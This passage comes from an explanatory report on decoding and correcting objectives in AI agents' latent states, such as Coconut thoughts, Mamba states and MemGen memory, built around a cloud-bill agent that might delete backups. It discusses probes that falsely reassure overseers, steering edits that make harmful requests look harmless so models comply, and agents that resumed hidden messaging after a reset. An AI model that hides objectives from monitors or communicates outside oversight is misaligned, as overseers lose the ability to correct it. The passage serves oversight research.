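One well-chosen example could be luck, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe automated the search. Their program looks for a complete written solution among the ten most probable tokens of each state. It works backwards from the answer and requires every number to appear before the result that depends on it.

In the GPT-2 Coconut model, the program found a valid solution in 65% of the problems that the model answered correctly, or 93% if it could also take numbers from the question. For a Coconut model built on Llama 3.2 1B and for two CODI models, it found one in only 8–17% of such problems, or 65–71% with numbers from the question, because these models mostly encode results and not the numbers that went into them. When the program searched for solutions borrowed from other problems, it found them in at most 8% of cases, so it was not just finding whatever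 it looked for. It also found a correct solution in 24–36% of the problems that the models got wrong, but in those cases an incorrect solution was encoded more strongly.

An overseer wouldn't normally have the correct solution to search for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a second program that proposes steps and tests each one three times, each time by changing a number in the question. For example, if Carmen solves 4 crosswords instead of 3, the decoded 30 should become 40. On problems that the GPT-2 Coconut model answered correctly, the program assembled a full solution 93% of the time when each step had to pass only one test, and 67% when each had to pass all three. Coconut on the larger Llama model scored up to 49 percentage points lower.

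These tests show that the vectors change with the question, but not that they affect the answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe do not claim that the models use the decoded solutions.

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, studied Coconut and CODI in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained a linear map to turn continuous thoughts into the hidden states of a model writing out the same steps. The mapped thoughts resembled those hidden states far more closely than the unmapped thoughts did. When the researchers projected the thoughts onto the vocabulary, the top token matched the written step 38% of the time.

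It is less clear that these patterns come from feeding thoughts back into the model. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained a control model in the same stages as Coconut, but gave it learned placeholder tokens where Coconut receives its own hidden states. On maths problems, the tokens decoded from this control matched steps of the written solution more often overall than those decoded from CODI.

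Hao and colleagues, who designed Coconut, tested it on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that ask which category something belongs to, given many rules such as "every A is a B". Coconut's early thoughts spread probability over several categories, and later ones concentrated it on those that led to the answer. Hao and colleagues inferred that the model was exploring several paths at once. But the control developed the same pattern without any feedback, so the pattern can't show that continuous thoughts perform the search.

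### Does the model use them?

Researchers have studied continuous thoughts by removing the vectors or replacing them with others. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) swapped the vectors between multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) altered them in a model that plays chess.

| Study | Models and parameters | Task | Change to the thoughts | Effect |
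|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilgren and Wiegreffe | Coconut and CODI, 124 million and 1 billion | Logic puzzles | End latent mode early | Answers rarely change, even with no thoughts |
| Dilgren and Wiegreffe | The same | School maths | End latent mode early | All models need at least some thoughts |
| Aswal and colleagues | Coconut and CODI, 124 million | Logic puzzles | Remove all | Accuracy goes from 98.0% to 97.8% (Coconut) and stays at 80.0% (CODI) |
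| Aswal and colleagues | The same | School maths | Remove all | Accuracy falls from 35.7% to 7.7% (Coconut) and from 41.8% to 25.6% (CODI) |
| Chang and colleagues | Coconut and CODI, 3 to 8 billion | Mostly school maths | Remove all | 10.7% of answers change |
| Chang and colleagues | The same | Mostly school maths | Insert all thoughts from another problem | 2.5% of answers change, against 95.0% for written reasoning |
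| Zhang and colleagues | Coconut, 7 to 8 billion | General knowledge | Swap between questions | 8–23% of answers change, against 53–75% for written reasoning |
| Kshirsagar | Coconut-style, 14 billion | Chess | Insert a fixed vector or add noise | No measurable change |
| Kshirsagar | The same | Chess | Remove all | Slightly worse play |

Coconut hardly needs its continuous thoughts on the logic puzzles, so it is hard to believe that it solves them by searching in latent mode. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer immediately, reason in writing or use continuous thoughts, so that all three modes had the same training. Coconut then did equally well on the puzzles whether it used continuous thoughts or answered immediately. Its advantage over ordinary models that answer immediately therefore probably comes from training on worked solutions, which those models never receive.

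Continuous thoughts seem to matter more in maths, but removing them can exaggerate how much. A model that has always had six thoughts before answering may fail without them partly because it is unused to answering that way. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's three-mode models, whose training included answering immediately, continuous thoughts improved maths accuracy by at most 5.9 percentage points and sometimes lowered it slightly. Aswal and colleagues found that removing the thoughts from a version of Coconut with a less orderly training schedule raised its maths accuracy from 30.8% to 39.1%.

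In a more informative experiment, Aswal and colleagues ran their models on one maths problem but replaced the hidden states at the thought positions with those from another problem. In both Coconut and CODI, this shifted the output strongly towards the other problem's answer, even though the context contained the original question. The thoughts in these small models therefore carry information that affects the answer.

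Chang and colleagues tried a similar transplant in larger models and changed only 2.5% of answers. Larger models may solve more of a problem directly from the question, but the two groups also trained their models and inserted the states differently. Chang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that continuous thoughts contain transferable reasoning plans, citing the 48.3% of transplants that moved the model towards the donor's answer. If that figure counts tiny shifts in probability, it is about what one would expect by chance.

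Editing a single early thought worked better. Shifting it in the direction that made the correct answer more likely changed up to 24.1% of answers. This shows that a thought can influence the answer when someone designs an edit for that purpose, but it is weaker evidence about what the thought does in an ordinary run.

Zhang and colleagues trained their Coconut models on logic puzzles and then swapped continuous thoughts on general-knowledge questions. The models had little reason to use continuous thoughts on such questions, so the small effect of the swaps may not apply to tasks the models had learned to solve using continuous thoughts.

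Kshirsagar's chess experiment tested whether reinforcement learning, which rewarded legal and strong moves, made a model depend more on its continuous thoughts. The share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61%, but the model did not get better at finding the best move. Replacing every thought with the same fixed vector made no measurable difference before or after this training. Replacing the thoughts with zeros left only 1% of moves legal before the training and 9% after. Since noise and a fixed vector were harmless, the zeros probably did damage because they were unusual input, not because information was missing. Kshirsagar concludes that the improvement is mostly in the weights. The experiment tested only one model on one game, and harder tasks might teach a model to use its thoughts more.

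### How can a readable pattern do nothing?

Suppose a probe reads a number from a hidden state h by calculating v · h, where v is the direction it has learned, while the rest of the network responds only to u · h. Adding a multiple of v to the state has these effects:

v · (h + av) = v · h + a|v|²

u · (h + av) = u · h + a(u · v)

If u and v are at right angles, u · v is zero, so the probe's reading changes while the network's response stays the same. A real network has many layers and responds in more complicated ways, but it can still contain information along directions that barely affect its answer.

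In Carmen's problem, the model might compute 30 in its second state and then compute it again from the question when it answers. The first 30 would be easy to read but wouldn't affect the answer. Training could also leave unused traces in Coconut's hidden states, which may still point towards the words of the solutions it first learned to write, even after the model has found another way to the answer.

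A model that performs well without its thoughts may still be influenced by them when they are present. Aswal and colleagues identified the directions in each thought to which the model's error was most sensitive. On the logic puzzles, erasing the part of the thought along those directions left accuracy unchanged. Strongly amplifying that part changed Coconut's answers much more often than amplifying random directions did. They conclude that influence is a matter of degree, although they saw this effect only after amplifying the directions far beyond their normal strength.

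A probe could give false reassurance if it finds an objective in a pattern that doesn't affect the agent's behavior. Suppose the cloud-bill agent reasons in continuous thoughts, and a probe finds the ban on deleting backups in them. The agent might instead be following the copy of the ban in its transcript. If compaction removed that copy, the agent could delete the snapshots while the probe still found the ban. Before relying on the probe, the engineer would have to change the vector and see whether the agent's choice changed.

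If continuous thoughts have little effect on what the agent does, they are unlikely to be steering it towards an aim that its text doesn't mention. The engineer should then look for the agent's objective mainly in its text and weights.

### DiffusionGemma's vectors

DiffusionGemma, the Google model that refines a whole block of text at once, offers a test on a larger model, with 26 billion parameters. Each round of refinement passes on a draft of the block, called the canvas, and a vector for each position in it. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 at some position and "dog" 0.3, the vector is 0.7 times the embedding of "cat" plus 0.3 times the embedding of "dog". The vectors are blends of words by design, whereas Coconut's thoughts aren't required to resemble words.

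In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Google DeepMind researchers kept only the tokens in these vectors with a probability above 3%. The model did as well as before on coding, maths and science tests. Even in the first rounds, over 85% of the remaining tokens were recognisable guesses at the final text, matching or resembling a word that ended up at or near the same position.

The model's opaque serial depth depends greatly on whether people can interpret the vectors. If nobody can, the upper bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma model. If people can, it falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma model's. The higher figure is based on 48 rounds of refinement, while the model usually takes 12 to 16.

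A follow-up, *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning*, found that keeping only the most likely token preserves most of the performance if the model refines its text more gradually. It also found rare cases where the rest of the vector matters. In one, the model had to choose a letter and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. It usually answered G and J. The researchers added some probability to H in the vector while leaving G as the most likely first letter. One round later, the second letter changed from J to K, which is three places after H. The vector therefore affected the answer in a way that people could predict from reading it.

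Someone who reads only the final text can still miss a step. The DeepMind researchers asked for a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, with the word "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. When the model succeeded, it often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the later terms that depended on it, and only then replaced it, so the 3 appeared only in the intermediate drafts.

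Engels, McDougall and colleagues acknowledge in *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* that even a complete set of drafts may not explain how the model got from one to the next. They also warn that a different design, or extensive training that rewards only results, could make future models' vectors much harder to read.

DiffusionGemma also keeps these vectors for only one canvas of 256 tokens. It starts the next canvas from the text alone, so it can't use the vectors to carry an objective through a long job.

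### Has anyone decoded an objective?

None of these studies has decoded an objective from continuous thoughts. The numbers in Carmen's problem are steps towards an answer, and the aim of answering the question comes from the prompt and training.

Zhang and colleagues came closest, training probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones and to detect a persona, such as a cheerful one. They then used the probes to edit the models' hidden states, in part to make a harmful request look harmless so that the model would answer it. This worked in 0–10% of cases when they edited the continuous thoughts, and in 12–58% when they edited the hidden states behind written reasoning. Editing the states of all generated tokens worked every time in three of the four models. Attempts to change the persona followed the same pattern, with edits to continuous thoughts having almost no effect.

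The models' activations therefore contained something that steered their behaviour, but intervening on the continuous thoughts was not an effective way to change it. Harmfulness is a property of the request, and a persona is closer to a disposition than to an objective. Neither shows how a model would store a specific instruction such as the ban on deleting backups.

These experiments differ greatly from the work of an agent that runs for days. The Coconut and CODI models used only five or six continuous thoughts per question. Most of the models learned from worked solutions, which probably made their thoughts easier to read. Dilgren and Wiegreffe expect vocabulary projection to work less well on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining, without worked solutions to imitate.

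The question also stayed in the context in nearly every test, so the models rarely needed to store it in their vectors. An agent whose instruction is no longer in its text would lose it unless its vectors carried it. Aswal and colleagues' maths experiment comes closest to this situation, because the thoughts came from a problem that was not in the context and still affected the answer. Those thoughts carried only a few numbers over a few steps.

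To test whether the vectors carry an objective, researchers could tell one group of agents managing cloud bills not to delete backups and tell another group that deletion is allowed. They would then remove both instructions from the text, keep the vectors, and let the agents work on unrelated machines for a thousand steps. If swapping the vectors between the groups also swapped which agents deleted backups, the vectors would be carrying the ban, and a probe trained on them would be reading information that affects the agents' behavior.

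## What has been read out of state-space models and latent memories?

In most experiments on continuous thoughts, the question stayed in the model's context. A pure state-space model such as Mamba can't look back at earlier text. If it ran the cloud-bill job, Monday's ban on deleting backups would affect Wednesday's choices only if the state still held a trace of it. Researchers have begun to decode such states, but nearly everything they have found is a fact, concept or belief rather than an objective.

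### What makes a shared state hard to read, and what helps

A transformer's cache has separate entries for each token, so a researcher can go straight to the ones for "Do not delete any backups". A recurrent state mixes all its tokens together. In Gated DeltaNet, a design used in the Qwen3.5 language models, every token writes to the same matrix S:

S<sub>t</sub> = α<sub>t</sub>(I − β<sub>t</sub>k<sub>t</sub>k<sub>t</sub><sup>⊤</sup>)S<sub>t−1</sub> + β<sub>t</sub>k<sub>t</sub>v<sub>t</sub><sup>⊤</sup>

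The key k<sub>t</sub> works like an address, and the value v<sub>t</sub> is the content. The forget gate α<sub>t</sub> shrinks the old matrix, β<sub>t</sub> sets the strength of the new write, and the term in brackets clears some of the old content at that address.

Suppose the model first writes the ban with key k<sub>1</sub>, then a machine's price with key k<sub>2</sub>. Both keys have length 1 and overlap slightly (k<sub>1</sub> · k<sub>2</sub> = 0.3), and α and β equal 1. A later token that looks up k<sub>1</sub> gets:

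k<sub>1</sub><sup>⊤</sup>S = 0.91v<sub>1</sub> + 0.3v<sub>2</sub>

When the model reads the ban back, it gets a slightly weaker version mixed with the price. *State Space Attention* (2026) attributes the poor recall of fixed-size states to this kind of interference. Interference is unavoidable over a long job. In the Qwen3.5 model that Young (2026) examines in *WriteSAE*, each key has 128 numbers, so at most 128 keys can be at right angles to one another, while an agent may process hundreds of thousands of tokens.

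On the other hand, the state has a fixed size, and its update is linear in the old state. If a researcher makes a small change to the matrix, later tokens write the same things to the changed and unchanged versions, so those writes cancel out when the researcher compares the two. Young uses this to predict how a change will affect the score of any word the model might output next:

change in score ≈ (product of the forget gates since the change) × (match with the current query) × (match with the word's output vector)

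All three factors come from one run of the model. For eight patterns that Young tested, the formula typically explained 98% of the variation in the measured effects. An LSTM has no such formula in general, because changing its state also changes its later gates.

Young then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes activations as combinations of a few recurring patterns, called features. To test a feature, Young replaced what the model had written at a given position with the matching feature. At 92.4% of positions, this disturbed the model's predictions less than deleting what the model had written. One feature responded to punctuation next to list numbers, another to newly introduced names, and a third to the continuation of factual statements.

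That result came from a model with 800 million parameters. In a version with 4 billion, replacement did no better than chance. The formula failed on Mamba-2. When Young retrained the autoencoder from other random starting points, fewer than 1% of the features reappeared, so an engineer who found a "ban" feature this way might not find it again after retraining.

### Tools borrowed from transformers

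Much of the early work tested whether interpretability tools built for transformers also work on recurrent models. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three of these tools on the recurrent language models Mamba and RWKV and found that they largely worked without modification.

One tool, the tuned lens, converts a layer's activations into a guess at the next word. As in transformers, the guesses improved from layer to layer. The researchers also used probes. They trained models to answer falsely when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and truthfully when it contained "Alice", then trained probes on easy "Alice" questions and tested them on hard "Bob" questions. Given one true and one false answer, the probes ranked the true one higher 71–78% of the time in Mamba and 52–75% of the time in a comparable transformer.

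Both tools read the residual stream, the vector that each layer updates and passes upwards for the current token. Transformers also have a residual stream, so it is not surprising that the tools transferred. The results provide little evidence about the recurrent state, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones.

Paulo and colleagues did apply the third tool, steering, to the state itself. They averaged the difference between a model's states after two opposite prompts, then added it to the state in a new run. In one example, they asked RWKV for a story about dogs and, just before the reply, added the difference between "Use French" and "Write in English" to its state once. The model wrote the story in French. Steering a transformer this way usually means adding the vector at every token, but the recurrent state carried the effect forward by itself. This is one of the few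 times researchers have put something like an instruction into a recurrent state. However, Paulo and colleagues selected the example and reported no success rate, and the story was short.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) found that Mamba recalls facts much as transformers do. Components in the middle layers had strong effects at the last token of the fact's subject, and later layers mattered most at the end of the prompt. Small edits to the model could insert new facts. The recalled facts came from training and were stored in the weights, so the work doesn't show where Mamba stores information it receives during use.

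*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still lists how recurrent states store and update information as an open question.

### How long do concepts stay readable?

In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) decoded the recurrent state of Mamba models with 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a change in the state would, on average, affect the model's final layer, and uses this estimate to translate the state into scores for words.

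In one test, Mamba-2 had to name the country across the northern border of the state that contains the Space Needle. The prompt did not mention Seattle. In one layer's state, "Seattle" was the lens's top word from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 while the model processed the words about the border, then returned at the end. The state seems to have kept the city available while the model processed other words.

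Another question required the model to connect emeralds with the month of May. "May" never entered the top 100 in the state, yet the model answered correctly. So an engineer who doesn't find the ban with this lens can't conclude that the model has lost it.

To measure capacity, Wang and Reid fed the models lists of 80 words. With the lens, they found about 7.5 earlier words in Mamba-1's state and 6.7 in Mamba-2's over the last quarter of the list, counting a word if it ranked in the top five at any layer. Decoding the same states another way yielded about 19 words in each. The figure for Pythia, a transformer of similar size, was 2.1, but this doesn't show that Mamba remembers more, because the count covered Pythia's residual stream and not its cache, where a transformer keeps most of what it has read.

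Telling the models to focus on a concept did not make the concept easier to read. In Mamba-2's state, a concept reached the top five in 15% of cases when the prompt told the model to focus on it, 17% when the prompt told the model to suppress it, and 20% in the control condition. In a 27-billion-parameter transformer from the researchers' earlier work, the instruction to focus raised the rate from 7% to 38%. The difference may come from size or training instead of architecture, because Pythia, which is also a transformer, didn't respond to the instruction either.

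Wang and Reid also tried changing the concepts. Their best method edited the state and residual stream together and put the new concept among Mamba-2's five most likely next words in 333 of 335 trials. But when the model had to use the concept to answer a question, it often output the concept instead of the answer. For example, after an edit from Einstein to Newton, a model asked for the first name should answer "Isaac", not "Newton". Similarly, an edit that gets the cloud-bill agent to mention backups might not get it to protect them.

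### Does an instruction control what the state keeps?

*Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) reports that two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters became less accurate at retrieving a person's number from a phone book as the phone book grew. The prompt named the person, then gave the phone book, and ended with a request for the number. Because the name came first, the models' gates should have been able to keep the one relevant entry and ignore the rest.

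The researchers then put a flag, such as the word "target", directly before the right entry. On long phone books, this more than doubled one model's accuracy. Probes also found the flagged information more reliably in the state. This suggests that without the flag, the models had failed to store the number properly.

To confirm that the gates were responsible, Yarden and colleagues copied the gate values for the number's ten digits from the flagged version into the unflagged version. Accuracy rose to almost the flagged level. Copying values the other way lowered it to the unflagged level. Amplifying the gates at those digits made the model's accuracy almost perfect.

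The problem seems to be timing. With the flag, the relevant entry could be identified with probes within one or two layers. Without the flag, this took nearly ten layers, and the gates took several more to reflect the entry's relevance. By then, the number had already passed through many of the layers that should have stored it.

The cloud-bill agent could fail in the same way. Monday's inventory has a line showing that the vol-7 snapshots are the only copies of the customer database, and the ban makes that line important. A Mamba-based agent might connect the two too late to store the line well, even if it still retained the ban. Yarden and colleagues decoded the requested information and its relevance, but not the request itself, so where such models hold an instruction remains unknown.

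Some designs don't rely on the state to hold instructions. *LiveMem* (2026) moves old context from a transformer's cache into a recurrent state but leaves the system instruction in the cache. This would protect a ban in the system instruction, but not one that the engineer typed in an ordinary message.

### MemGen's "planning memory"

Latent memory for agents usually takes the form of extra vectors added to a language model. *Implicit Graph, Explicit Retrieval* (2026) describes such memory as largely opaque. Zhang, Fu and Yan (2025) are more optimistic, reporting in *MemGen* that their system developed distinct kinds of memory, including one for planning, without being trained to.

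MemGen adds two small trained modules, a trigger and a weaver, to a language model whose own weights stay fixed. At punctuation marks, the trigger determines whether the model pauses. If it does, the weaver turns the model's current hidden states into new vectors, typically two to eight, and inserts them before the model continues. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, MemGen raised success on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, from 58.9% to 90.6%, compared with 85.6% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

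The inserted vectors are not readable. When Zhang and colleagues forced them into words, they got strings such as "UPPORT...eniable certif". They therefore looked for functions in another way:

1. They averaged the vectors in each memory to get one point per memory.
2. A standard algorithm, K-means, sorted the points into a preset number of clusters.
3. They ran the agent on trivia questions while discarding memories close to one cluster's centre.
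4. People labelled each failed run with one of eight types of failure, such as a planning error or a badly formatted answer.

Removing cluster 2 substantially increased failures in planning and combining several pieces of information, so Zhang and colleagues called it planning memory. Removing cluster 3 caused more errors in using tools and formatting answers, so they called it procedural memory. They described clusters 1 and 4 as working memory, although removing cluster 1 also hurt planning.

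This is suggestive, but the evidence for separate faculties is weak. K-means produces however many clusters the user specifies, whether or not the data fall into natural groups. The paper gives that number as four but refers to clusters numbered 0 to 4, which is five. The removal rule is also loose. It discards a memory if the target cluster's centre is among the ten points nearest to that memory, out of all the cluster centres and the embeddings of the whole vocabulary. Several centres could be among those ten, so removing "cluster 2" may also have removed memories from other clusters.

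The study also doesn't describe a control that removes the same number of memories at random. Without one, a cluster could appear to serve planning because its memories tend to occur when the agent is planning. In the examples from school maths problems, memories inserted at the start of a solution decode to repetitions of "even", while later ones decode to other patterns, such as "-animate", so the clusters may partly reflect position.

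Even if cluster 2 helps with planning, nobody has shown that it contains a plan, let alone an objective. The question stayed in the agent's context throughout. MemGen stores what it learned from past tasks in the weaver's weights, and the weaver generates new vectors from the current context each time. To test for a stored plan, researchers could swap cluster 2 memories between two runs with different plans and see whether the agents' next steps changed.

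### States designed to be readable

Instead of decoding a state after training, designers can give it a readable structure from the start. Xiao (2026), in *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, proposes splitting an agent's state into two parts:

b<sub>t</sub> = (μ<sub>t</sub>, Σ<sub>t</sub>)

Here μ<sub>t</sub> is the agent's estimate of something it can't observe directly, and Σ<sub>t</sub> is its uncertainty about that estimate. The agent chooses its actions based on these two quantities.

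Xiao tested the idea on a small guessing game. Each round has a hidden label, +1 or −1, and the agent receives noisy readings of it without knowing how noisy they are. It can wait for another reading, giving up 0.05 points, or guess, gaining 1 point if right and losing 1 if wrong. The new design averaged 0.919 points per round, compared with 0.924 for an ordinary recurrent summary. With more noise than in training, the new design averaged 0.650 and the ordinary summary 0.643. These differences are within the variation between three training runs, and the test used a simplified stand-in for RWKV.

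An engineer could tell from this agent's μ and Σ which label it favours and how sure it is, but not what it is trying to do. A second agent, trained to guess wrong on purpose, could have the same μ and Σ after the same readings and make the opposite guess. The objective would be in the weights that turn beliefs into actions.

The labels "estimate" and "uncertainty" may also become less reliable in a larger system. In the pilot, μ and Σ come from a running average and a running measure of spread, so their meaning is clear. In the full design, the network would learn to compute them, and training for reward alone would not ensure that they keep that meaning. Xiao added a training target that tied them to the correct beliefs, but this lowered the score under heavier noise to 0.634.

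Other designs make different parts of memory readable. *NextMem* (2026) compresses text into vectors from which a decoder can reconstruct the original, so an engineer could check which facts an agent has stored. *State Space Attention* keeps exact entries for a limited number of tokens, which an engineer could list. But entries in the deeper layers also carry traces of earlier, discarded tokens, so the ban could be missing from the list and still have some influence.

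### The closest results to a decoded objective

Seattle, the phone numbers and the text NextMem reconstructed are facts or concepts, while Xiao's state encodes a belief. The French story comes closest to an objective among the recurrent-state results, because the added vector came from an instruction and directed a whole reply.

Better evidence comes from an ordinary transformer. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model lists of two to four sub-tasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They identified 122 attention heads (components that gather information from earlier tokens) whose output indicated which sub-task the model would do next. Using the output from three tokens before the model started a sub-task, they could produce a matching English description more than 90% of the time, counting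 partial matches. When they transplanted the output from a Python program into a C++ one, the model carried out the same sub-task in C++ in up to 96% of cases, which suggests that the output specified the sub-task but not the exact code.

The model kept representing the sub-task while it wrote the code, but Sen Sharma and colleagues argue that it did not carry the goal forward in its activations. They propose that the model repeatedly rereads the task description, compares it with the code so far and works out what remains. Changing what the attention heads read from the description partway through one sub-task could redirect the model to another, which supports this proposal.

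A pure state-space model would have to carry the goal in its state rather than in a cache. If an engineer decoded the ban on Wednesday from a model that combines state-space and transformer layers, the state might have carried it, or the model might have reread it from the cache. Removing the ban from the cache and decoding again would help distinguish the two.

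## Can an objective in latent state be corrected without a full reset?

Suppose the cloud-bill engineer mistakenly told the agent on Monday that it could delete old snapshots. On Wednesday morning, before the agent has deleted anything, the engineer learns that the vol-7 snapshots are the only copies of the customer database and wants to withdraw the permission. Wiping the agent's memory would remove the permission, but would also discard two days of useful work, including the inventory of disks and the record of $15,000 in savings.

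| Correction | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| New instruction | Nothing | Everything, including the permission and any conclusions the agent drew from it |
| Targeted edit | The text or pattern that someone has identified | The rest, including any effects of the permission elsewhere |
| Rollback to a saved state | Everything since the save, useful or not | Everything before the save |
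| Replay with the instruction changed | The permission and its direct effect on later vectors | Tool results, and the agent's old words if the engineer feeds them back in |
| Full reset | All text memory and latent state | The weights |

A full reset can't remove a disposition, because it doesn't change the weights. In the Hugging Face incident, a server rebuild erased the agents' shared messages and so worked like an accidental reset. A day after tests resumed, agents were leaving each other messages again.

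### Correcting text memory

If the agent keeps its objective in text, the engineer can find the sentence that gives permission and replace it. It is harder to find everything the agent has concluded from that sentence. By Wednesday its notes might include these lines:

> To do: delete vol-7 snapshots (approved), saves $6,000.
> Database servers: leave at current size, target will be met without them.

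A search for "delete" or "vol-7" finds the first line but not the second, which the agent wrote only because it was counting on the $6,000. If the second line stays, the agent may overlook possible savings on the database servers.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, tested a simple version of this problem, in which a history contained an outdated record and a conclusion based on it. When they hid only the record, Llama-3.1-70B answered 46 of 50 questions about the current situation correctly. When they also hid the conclusion, it answered all 50 correctly. Four other models had perfect scores with only the record hidden.

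Removing too much can also cause errors. In another task, one record gave a duration of 12 hours, and a later one changed it to 18 and said to use the earlier unit. Hiding the whole first record made six of eight models give fewer complete answers. Some left out the unit or got it wrong, while others gave the right answer but didn't stop writing. Hiding only the number 12 preserved every answer. Similarly, if the engineer tells the agent to "make it 10% instead", the agent still needs Monday's message for the $100,000 baseline.

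### Editing the Sokoban agent's plan

Latent state has no sentence to replace, so an editor needs to know which direction to move a vector in, and how far. Researchers have tested such edits most thoroughly on the Sokoban network, whose hidden state holds the planned moves for each square. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues edited this state with the same probes they had used to read it. For a state h and a probe direction p, the probe's reading is h · p, and the edit is:

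h′ = h + p max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖²

This is the smallest change that raises the reading to a chosen level α. If the reading is already that high, the formula changes nothing. With h = (1, −1), p = (3, 4) and α = 30, the calculation is:

h · p = 3 − 4 = −1

‖p‖² = 9 + 16 = 25

h′ = (1, −1) + (31/25) × (3, 4) = (4.72, 3.96)

The new reading is 3 × 4.72 + 4 × 3.96 = 30. Bush and colleagues used a simpler edit, h′ = h + p, which here gives (4, 3) and a reading of 24. This edit raises the reading by the same amount whatever its starting value, so it can fall short of the target or overshoot it. Taufeeque and colleagues also set the readings for the other directions to zero, and report needing this more precise method to see effects on hard levels.

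Their edits could still be too strong. In the example, the change is more than four times as long as the original vector. In the experiments, high values of α sometimes made the agent move at random.

In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the path channels directly, without a probe. The table shows how often the agent's behaviour changed as intended.

| What the edit targeted | Probe, average | Probe, best case | Channels |
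|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 49.3% | 82.5% | 86.3% |
| Direction of the agent | 7.1% | 20.7% | 53.2% |
| Box and agent directions together | Not tested | Not tested | 88.1% |
| Next box to push | 5.5% | 15.1% | Not tested |
| Next target to fill | 4.6% | 13.2% | Not tested |
| Immediate next action | Not tested | Not tested | 98.9–99.7% |

For box directions, the best-case score counts an edit as successful if the agent follows any of the three alternative directions. The researchers added this score because the agent tended not to follow edits that would leave a box stuck. The channel scores also count any alternative action, so they are comparable with the best-case column. Channel edits probably worked better than probe-based edits because the probes also drew on channels that merely correlated with the plan. The score for agent directions is lower partly because the agent-direction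 channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

Clearing the plan instead of editing it sharply lowers the agent's solve rate. Wiping all 59 path channels at each step caused the 57.6% drop described earlier, and wiping a random 37 of them caused a 41.3% drop. Neither intervention removes the agent's drive to fill targets, because that drive is in the weights.

### Why changing a move doesn't change the objective

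The edits that worked best changed the agent's next action, which is weak evidence of its aims. Edits to the next target, which is more like a short-term aim, succeeded in only 4.6% of cases on average. The probe for the next target was also the least accurate of the four, so the network may store this information in a form that the probe missed.

The researchers could hold the agent to one of two equally good plans. But when they imposed an inferior plan and then stopped editing, the agent usually worked out a better one and followed it. They suggest this may be because they edited only one square and left contradictory information in the others. Another possible explanation is that the weights still favoured routes that fill the targets efficiently.

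An edit that stops the cloud-bill agent from deleting the snapshots at one step could fail in the same way. The agent would still need to save $5,000 and would still treat the snapshots as available, so it might delete them the next time it reviewed its options. An edit that changed the objective would also affect choices nobody edited. For example, the agent would spare other backups and look for savings on the database servers.

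Wang and Reid found a similar gap in Mamba-3, a recent state-space language model. When they edited its recurrent state and residual stream together, the new concept was among the five most likely next words in 677 of 728 trials. But on questions that required reasoning from the new concept, the joint edit produced the right answer in none of 90 trials, while editing the recurrent state alone produced it in 16. The unedited model had answered only 27 of the 90 original questions correctly, so part of the failure may be because the questions were too hard for it.

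### Waiting for an instruction to fade

The engineer could also leave the agent running and hope that the old permission fades from its state. In the simplest linear recurrence, the state is a single number that the network multiplies by a factor a at each step before adding the new input:

h<sub>t</sub> = a h<sub>t−1</sub> + b<sub>t</sub>

If the permission contributes b<sub>s</sub> at step s, one step later its share of the state is a b<sub>s</sub>, and two steps later it is a² b<sub>s</sub>. After n steps, the remaining trace is:

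aⁿ b<sub>s</sub>

With a = 0.99, as in the LSTM example, about 0.004% of the contribution is left after 1,000 steps. With a = 0.9999, about 90% is left after 1,000 steps, and the contribution takes roughly 46,000 steps to fall to 1%. A real layer has many such numbers with different factors, so the permission could be gone from some and almost intact in others.

In Mamba, the permission would survive a long run of tokens with small step sizes, since *PerfMamba* (2025) notes that such tokens barely change the state. Waiting for the permission to fade would also mean losing Monday's inventory if the layer recorded both in the same numbers.

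Some recurrent designs can overwrite an old item. Gated DeltaNet, for example, clears the old content at a key when it writes there, which *The Query Knows What to Forget* (2026) calls targeted correction. Plain linear attention only adds to its state, so old associations remain until later additions happen to cover them (*Gated DeltaNet-2*, 2026).

How much of the permission the withdrawal clears depends on how similar their keys are. If the keys overlap by c, a share of 1 − c² of the permission remains. That is 91% at c = 0.3, as in the earlier example, and 19% at c = 0.9. With identical keys, the withdrawal completely replaces the permission. Wording the withdrawal much like the original message might therefore help, but the engineer can't choose the keys, and in deeper layers they also depend on the surrounding text.

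### Subtracting the trace

An engineer who knows b<sub>s</sub> and the factors could calculate the trace and subtract it. In a single linear layer, this gives exactly the state the layer would have had without the permission, provided the later inputs and factors would have been the same.

Deeper layers are different because they have already processed the first layer's output at every step. Suppose the first layer halves its state at each step and adds the new input. The permission contributes 4 at step 1, and ordinary tokens contribute 1 each at steps 2 and 3. The second layer squares the first layer's value and adds the result to a running total.

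| State | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, with the permission | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| First layer, without it | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Second layer, with the permission | 16 | 25 | 31.25 |
| Second layer, without it | 0 | 1 | 3.25 |

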